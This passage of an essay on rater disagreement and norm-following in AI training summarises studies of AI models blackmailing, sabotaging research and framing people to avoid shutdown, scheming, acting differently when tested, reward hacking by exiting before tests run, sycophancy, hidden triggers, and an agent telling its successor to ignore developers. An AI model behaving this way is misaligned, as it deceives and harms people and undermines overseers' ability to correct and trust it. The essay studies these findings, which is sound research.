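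*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. An AI judge matched the most popular label more often when more people had chosen it. The paper therefore treats disagreement among people as a measure of how difficult an item is. This makes sense for mistakes, since hard sums divide people more than easy ones, but it makes less sense for taste, because people can disagree about long answers even when each of them easily knows which length they prefer.

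### People and countries

The raters in such datasets often work from a company's instructions. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, wanted people's own opinions, so they gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

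Before the conversations, participants rated how much various qualities mattered to them. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about how important it was for a model's values to match their own, where the average was 54 and the answers varied widely. These ratings corresponded only weakly to the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task may be partly responsible, but Wittgenstein's remark about definitions and judgements would also lead us to expect this, since people can agree that an answer should be helpful without agreeing on which answers are helpful.

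The ranking of the models depended on who was judging and on the subject. Mistral-7b rose seven places when only participants from Africa were counted, llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, and palm-2 fell four in the United States. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly in ordinary ones. Some of these shifts may be chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave very unstable rankings. In the US sample, the most popular model would win 45% of the time against three others picked at random. This is well above the 25% that chance would give, but most people would still have preferred another model.

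Seven religious and seven irreligious participants in PRISM asked some version of "Does God exist?", and in general people's ratings differed even when they had asked the same thing. These fourteen people disagreed about the answer to a shared question, which is a clear case of disagreement in opinions. But PRISM could hardly have found a deeper disagreement, because all its participants spoke English and worked through the same recruitment website.

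*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in their own languages. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to express different values, for example a religious outlook, a secular one and a balance of the two. In every country, choices clustered around the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions.

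A country is a poor candidate for the community whose agreement sets the standard. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM to train a separate reward model for each of seven countries. This may capture real differences between countries such as Chile and New Zealand, but the model for Chile would still have to combine the judgments of Chileans who disagree with one another.

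Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found that raters can appear to agree because the answers they are shown all express similar values. In one example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that mentions their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the sampled answers are secular, a religious rater can only choose the best of those, and her choice will look like the other raters' choices. When the researchers sampled four answers at a time from 21 models, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

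### Is anyone right when raters split 60/40?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a note to a colleague whose mother has died. The note ends with the hope that the colleague will be back at work soon. Six of ten raters find this tactless and four find it warm.

On the simplest reading of Kripke's account, no one is entitled to call either verdict correct, because that would require a community that agrees, and a bare majority is not the kind of agreement Kripke had in mind. None of the ten raters is like a child whose sums are so bizarre that her teacher says she has not learned to add.

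But Kripke's account mainly concerns when we may say that someone has mastered a word, and the raters could pass that test. All ten would presumably call it tactless to begin the note with a joke about the funeral. If they agree on many such cases, each of them may say that the others mean what she means by "tactless". They can then disagree about the last line and still say this of one another. The account leaves open which of them is right, and perhaps whether anyone is.

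Critics of the community view can say that most of the raters are mistaken. For Baker and Hacker, what accords with a rule does not depend on how many people think so. This is clearly the best answer for the Sieve of Eratosthenes, where six raters out of ten, or all ten, might be wrong. It is less clear how to apply it to the note. Their Crusoe could check his marks against a master pattern, but nobody has a master pattern for tact. We could ask the colleague how she felt when she read the note, but she might be unusually thick-skinned.

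McDowell's position suits this case better. In his 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason", he extends Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to ethics. He argues that a kind person can reliably tell what kindness requires, but that nobody could write this knowledge down as a set of rules. However carefully someone wrote the rules, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong.

McDowell argues that even using "add 2" consistently doesn't consist in following a formula. People continue the series in the same way past 1000 because they share reactions and a sense of what counts as the same, and we don't conclude that arithmetic is arbitrary. If arithmetic can do without a formula that applies itself, the lack of one in ethics doesn't show that there is nothing to be right about, as many philosophers would infer because they assume that consistency requires a formula.

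On this view, the note may really be tactless even though four competent people cannot see it and the other six cannot prove it. When the six run out of reasons, they can only ask the four to look again, perhaps by describing how it feels to read a letter like that in the week of a funeral. But the four can make the same appeal. McDowell shows that there can be a standard even when people disagree, but he does not show how to tell who has grasped it.

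### Better and worse judges of feeling

Wittgenstein discusses a similar difficulty near the end of his remarks from 1948 and 1949. People with normal sight generally agree about colours, and there are tests for colour-blindness, but there is no such general agreement about whether an expression of feeling is genuine. I may be quite sure that a man is not pretending and still fail to convince a third person. Wittgenstein asks whether the third person must then have made a mistake in his reasoning or observations, and leaves the question unanswered.

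Yet Wittgenstein says that some people have better judgement than others in such matters, and that predictions based on their judgement will generally be more correct. Some people can learn this judgement through experience, but not by taking a course. Another person can teach them by giving the right tip from time to time. The learner acquires correct judgements rather than a technique. There are rules, "but they do not form a system", and only experienced people can apply them properly.

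The evidence for these judgements includes subtleties of glance, gesture and tone, which Wittgenstein calls "imponderable". Someone may be able to tell a genuine loving look from a pretended one without being able to describe the difference. But Wittgenstein does not accept every claim to such insight. If there were imponderable evidence about the structure of a chemical, he says, we would still have to confirm it through consequences that we could weigh. Likewise, documents may later confirm an expert's feeling that a painting is genuine.

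This is more useful to a developer than McDowell's account. A rater with good judgment about tact should be better than others at predicting how bereaved people will react to such notes, even if nobody can be certain about this one. Wittgenstein admits that the consequences are diffuse, and a judge who is excellent in general can still be wrong in a particular case.

Wittgenstein's remarks apply only to a limited extent here, because they are about whether a feeling is genuine, and a person is either pretending or not. Tact depends more on the people involved, and it is hard to imagine what an expert on the correct length of answers could predict. Wittgenstein himself asks whether, in some cases, the game just ends with one person liking what another does not.

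### Counting raters or weighing their judgement

Ordinary reward modelling gives every rater's choice the same weight. Pooling the choices cancels out random slips, but *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) warns that it can amplify a bias that raters share. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the more tactful of two notes. With five raters, the majority will choose it 68% of the time, and with 101 raters, about 98% of the time. If each rater's chance is only 40%, those figures fall to 32% and about 2%. Hiring more raters therefore helps only if they are better than chance on the question at issue.

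If developers knew how often each rater was right, they could do better by weighting the votes than by counting them equally. When raters err independently and the two options start out equally likely to be right, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). This is about 2.20 for an experienced rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for an ordinary rater who is right 60% of the time. The experienced rater should therefore outvote five ordinary raters who disagree with her, but not six.

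The formula requires a way to find out who is right other than counting the same votes. The usual screening test measures agreement with the company's researchers, so weights based on it would favour people who resemble the researchers. Later outcomes, such as whether the program worked or how the bereaved person took the letter, would be better evidence where they exist.

Relevant experience also need not be a formal qualification. A rater who has lost a parent may judge the note better than a professional editor. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that people whose own lives bear on a task are scarce on crowdwork platforms, and that a majority vote will overrule them. For instance, older people can have different views about ageing from the mostly young workers who label text about it.

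Weighting also gives power to whoever chooses the weights. Kirk and colleagues simulated a small group of Americans choosing one model for everybody. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to pick models that served the average American slightly better than those picked by a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off, which the average did not show.

How a developer should handle disagreement therefore depends on its kind. Specialists should count for more when raters differ about a fact, and experienced people probably should when raters differ about how to apply a standard they share. If raters differ because a request is unclear, the model can ask the user. Experience doesn't make one person's taste in layout more correct than another's. If raters have different standards, for instance about how much caution matters, giving some of them more weight means choosing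 whose standard to follow, and it would be misleading to call that expertise.

### What happens when raters talk

Raters who can talk to each other may find out which kind of disagreement they have. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried to distinguish two kinds before addressing them. They asked people to rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. Their tool measured separately how unsure each person was and how far people differed from one another. The researchers added context where individuals were unsure. Where people differed, a group discussed the case, and the researchers turned the result into new guidelines.

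In the 10% of cases where people were most unsure, context reduced uncertainty by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. In the 10% of cases with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs but only 11.2% for comments. Perhaps people are more willing to give way about whether two words are similar than about whether a remark is hateful.

Adding context to every case slightly increased disagreement, by about 2% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments. This may be because people hedge their ratings when they don't know what a remark refers to, and discover that they have different standards when they learn more. Likewise, the raters in the video game example might disagree more once they had read the whole script.

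In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers discuss how to classify texts in one task with objective answers and one that was more subjective. Discussion could make the answers more accurate, but whether it settled a case depended on how much the workers had disagreed, why, and how much and how well they talked. None of these experiments involved choosing between a chatbot's answers, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

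Experts can also settle differences that no one else could have settled from their first judgements alone. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes two experts who disagreed about 336 utterances and later reached a consensus on them. Researchers gave language models the experts' original labels and had the models debate. The models reached the experts' consensus only about half the time, roughly as often as a coin toss would if the experts always chose one of their two original labels. Either the models argued badly, or the experts' conversation brought in considerations that the labels did not contain.

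Raters can agree after a discussion and still be wrong, since a confident colleague can wear the others down. But a rater who was convinced can usually say what convinced her and apply it to the next case, while one who merely gave in may go back to her old verdict. Discussion is useful even when it doesn't produce agreement, because if the ten raters have explained themselves and still split six to four over the note, a slip or a missing detail is a much less likely explanation than it was when the developer had only the votes.

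## Does explaining a standard change what training teaches?

A rater who explains her verdict to a colleague gives him a reason he can use on the next pair of answers. A low reward by itself makes an answer less likely, but it includes no reason that the policy could apply to a different answer or offer to someone who objects. It is therefore hard to see how reward alone could bring about uptake, the fourth condition, in which the learner uses the standard to correct itself and to justify what it does. Developers have tried to add reasons during training.

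### Two early attempts

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model revises its answers according to written principles and then learns from the revised answers, which need not mention the principles. This is like giving a pupil a corrected copy of his homework without the teacher's comments. In the later stage, which uses AI feedback, the policy again receives only a numerical reward.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to use the text of its safety rules when it reasons. Engineers show a model the rules and have it write out reasoning that refers to them before it answers. They then delete the rules from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, a second model that can see the rules scores the answers. In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein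 counted a rule as involved in a calculation when the rule's expression formed part of the calculation. A model trained this way often meets that test.

Baum and colleagues report that similar training against scheming reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules from 13.0% to 0.4%. The model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, in 4.5% of cases instead of 2.3%. Models behave better when they think they are being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests.

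### The same behaviour with and without reasons

Neither method shows whether the reasons themselves matter, because training changed the behaviour and the reasons together. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which acted harmfully in 22% of runs, averaged over three simulated dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

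Researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined to act unethically reduced the rate of unethical behavior only to 15%. For a second set, they added an instruction while generating the answers, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about disagreement, and deleted it before training. The model declined in these answers too, but was more likely to discuss its values. In one, it explains that altering performance data would falsify records and decides to argue openly that the criterion is flawed. Training on the best set of this kind reduced the rate to about 3%.

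In the next dataset, which was less like the test, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The table shows each dataset's size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training data | Size | Harmful acts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Model declines in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Model declines and discusses its values | 30 million | about 3% |
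| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Model advises users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Most of the effect depended on a revision step, in which Claude reread each draft beside the relevant part of its *constitution* and rewrote the advice to fit. The constitution is a document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants the model to have. Without the revision step, the rate was 19%. Claude had already been told to respect the constitution when writing the drafts, so advice that was roughly in the right spirit was not enough.

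These comparisons don't perfectly isolate the effect of reasons. The instruction may have made the answers more careful in other ways, and a cleaner test would include a set with equally long but irrelevant reasons. Anthropic was also testing its own models. Still, every answer in the first two sets showed the same decision, so the decision itself can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%.

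Training on behaviour alone also seemed to carry over less well to new cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on close copies of the dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

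Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents written to resemble ordinary web text. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes its reasons. None was about blackmail, yet training on both kinds reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from questions and answers with the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models learn facts from documents, but may learn from invented conversations that an assistant makes things up when asked about itself.

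They do not claim that these methods would stop a model from cheating where training rewards cheating. A low score on one set of dilemmas also does not rule out harm in others. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked for such failures again, using simulations with frontier models from six developers.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

In 2025, researchers tried the opposite of explaining why a behaviour is wrong. They told a model to behave badly, trained it on examples of the bad behaviour, and hoped it would behave better afterwards.

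The idea grew out of a strange result from Jan Betley and colleagues. They found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions and sometimes praised Nazis, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Models trained on the same code did not become harmful on the standard questions if the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

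Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a method. They put an instruction describing the unwanted behaviour before each training example and left it out when testing the model. In a simple case, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English, often still in capitals. When the training examples contained insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" removed almost all of the wider misalignment, although the model still wrote insecure code.

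The meaning of the instruction mattered. An instruction stating that the model's code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a nearly identical one stating only that users often ask for code did not.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, got similar results by asking for the bad behaviour outright. They trained a model on programs that passed one visible test and failed on everything else. When the training prompts requested such programs, the model later wrote fewer of them and more correct ones. In another experiment, they trained a model on examples in which the user's answer to a mathematics problem was always right and the model praised the user. Such training normally teaches a model to agree with users who are wrong. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this effect.

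The models in both papers learned by imitating examples. A team at Anthropic then tried the method in reinforcement learning, and *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the test with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model was given 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, for example by ending the program before any test ran. In one version, the prompt added that *reward hacking* (collecting a reward without doing the task as intended) counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time, with or without this sentence. Those trained without the sentence also became more misaligned in unrelated tests, some of which gave them a chance to commit blackmail or frame a colleague, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. But researchers at the UK AI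 Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tried.

In these runs, the tests rewarded the same cheating, and only the accompanying text differed. A child whose coach praises a punch in a boxing lesson learns something different from a child whose friends praise the same punch in the playground, because the setting helps determine what the praise teaches.

The "+2" pupil's answers up to 1000 fit both his rule and the teacher's. Similarly, cheating on a test fits the standard "do what the prompt allows" if the prompt allows cheating, but otherwise it fits standards such as "get the reward whatever people want". A sentence in the prompt can therefore change which standards fit the rewarded behaviour without changing the behaviour or the reward. Tan and colleagues give a compatible but more mechanical explanation. An instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so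 training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

### Does the model understand the permission?

If the model took the sentence as permission, its behaviour should depend on what the sentence means. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that it sometimes depends on much less. They retested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 still gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but when the researchers added a note saying the question was for a class and had a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of its answers were harmful. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

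Another experiment used 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. The researchers then trained it under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most training runs, the model almost never called itself Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it. It also often did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

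A learner who understood the first instruction as permission would not understand the second that way too. Here the words seem to work like the switch in the *Blue Book*, which lights the bulb whatever is written on it. But the failure of Tan's near copy shows that meaning can matter, and some triggers are more specific. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using wrong answers it had written itself when instructed to. Instructions with a similar or opposite meaning then caused no harmful answers to other questions. Only the original instruction caused them, in 11.6% of cases, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

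Jose and Stastny tried to teach the permission in advance instead of putting it in the prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. This succeeded by every measure of what the model said. It described reward hacking favourably, held to that view when the experimenters argued against it, and judged its own cheating more kindly. They then rewarded it for cheating, as before. It became more misaligned than the models not trained on the documents, with combined scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

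The documents did work when they linked things the model had not already connected. In a second experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, the model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions, which cheating alone had not caused. Jose and Stastny think that pretraining had already linked cheating to bad character, and that their documents were too few to break the link. They used one model and one set of tasks, and accept that larger or more specific collections might do better. Anthropic's task was easier, because the training that followed its documents also rewarded harmlessness.

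### Stating a standard and using it

Some models can describe what training has taught them without being told. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code called their own code insecure, although the training examples never described it that way. They also found, as Tan and colleagues note, that models with a hidden trigger agreed with a statement that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message.

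Adopting a standard requires the learner to treat some performances as mistakes, which takes more than being able to describe its own behaviour. A man may know that he hums when he is nervous without thinking that he ought to. There is a little evidence of models treating some performances as mistakes. Without the new training, Anthropic's models often reasoned that blackmail was a grey area and went ahead because a shutdown would prevent them from pursuing their goal. In one example after training on the advice data, the model considers five options, rejects blackmail as manipulation that its goal cannot justify, and accepts the shutdown as a legitimate decision. The researchers chose these examples, but the model is at least assessing its own options before it acts. The rewriting step is also a kind of self-correction, since Claude compared its own draft with a written standard and changed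 it.

Such evidence is not conclusive. Jose and Stastny's model could also state the new standard, defend it and apply it to its own work, yet it went on to behave like a model with a different standard.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes *norm-sensitive* systems from *norm-responsible* ones. A norm-sensitive system follows norms closely and adjusts when someone points out a violation. A norm-responsible system also recognises itself as bound by those norms, treats its claims as its own commitments and can answer for breaking them. He thinks current language models are norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible. If a user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, it will apologise and use the right name for the rest of the conversation, but it may make the same mistake in a new one. Leighton takes this to show that the chatbot adjusts to correction without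 owning its claims.

The example may show only that the chatbot has no memory of the conversation. A person with severe amnesia might repeat a mistake every morning and still be embarrassed by it each time. Leighton has a better case, in which a model reasons to one verdict on a dilemma and then to the opposite verdict when asked again in different words. Giving it a record of its earlier answer would not solve this unless it also treated the contradiction as something it had to explain. He says the gap is one of kind and that better training will not close it. But he limits his argument to current systems, so it does not rule out a future model that reconciles its verdicts.

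Training with reasons removes some of the contrast he draws. Corrections in a conversation can include a reason but do not last, while ordinary RLHF has a lasting effect but gives no reason. Training on documents and worked examples can give reasons and have a lasting effect. However, Kutasov and colleagues found a sign that the model does not entirely hold the standard as its own. After training on the constitution, models gave answers closer to it when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A pupil who can say what the school expects but answers differently when asked for his own view has learned the rule without fully adopting it.

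### Is a written norm only an input?

Baum and colleagues argue that rewards can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against other rewards, and they anticipate the objection that developers now give models the norms in writing. They answer that a written norm is an input to the policy rather than a separate way of teaching it, and that rewards for scored behaviour determine how the policy responds to that input. A policy that treats the text as authoritative and one that obeys it only when obedience is rewarded will behave alike wherever someone would notice the difference. Reasoning that cites the norm doesn't show which policy the model has learned, since training can reward reasoning too.

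The input may not stay as the developers wrote it. Agents on long tasks write summaries for the instance that will continue the work, and an unreleased OpenAI model sometimes wrote in them that the next instance should ignore the developers' messages. OpenAI found that this brought no extra reward and suspects a bug.

Those who claim that reward alone determines what a model does with a text are right that reading a rule is different from being governed by it, which is also true of people. A tax official has read the regulations, but his upbringing and career decide whether he applies them to his friends. In the inoculation experiments, however, the reward was the same and the text changed the outcome, so the model must already have been disposed to treat a permitted act differently from a forbidden one. It presumably acquired much of that disposition in pretraining, which doesn't use rewards.

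Baum and colleagues exempt explanatory documents from their claim about prices, but they add that such data contain no information about what the policy does when nobody would notice. This is true in the sense that the documents don't record the policy's own conduct. But a story can describe an AI that keeps a secret although nobody is watching, and training on it may affect what a model does in that situation. Baum and colleagues are still right that a story can't provide evidence that it has worked. Its effect may also wear off if training rewards success. Anthropic's improvements survived reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness, which is a much easier test than training that rewards completing tasks.

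### Explanations need training too

A follower of Wittgenstein could object that giving reasons brings a learner no closer to the rule, since the "+2" pupil can interpret an explanation in his own way as easily as he did the order. If every explanation needed another, teaching would never end, and if teaching ends in training, the explanation seems unnecessary.

One of the voices in section 87 of the *Investigations* similarly asks how an explanation can help if it is not the final one. The reply is that an explanation needs another only where this would prevent a misunderstanding. A signpost is in order if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances. So despite the regress, explanations work for learners who already share enough of the practice, just as a recipe works for someone who can cook.

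In a small experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". A prompt that relied on one of these associations could then inoculate the model during further training. The same kind of prompt did not inoculate a model that had not gone through the first stage of training.

A pretrained model has been trained on far more explanations than any child hears, along with examples of what people do with them, so it is not surprising that explanations affect what it learns. But they may not affect it the way they would affect a person. In an experiment on agreeing with users, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as a training instruction, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. Few English speakers would expect the change of verb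 to matter, and the researchers discovered that it did only by training the model on each version and testing it on new problems.
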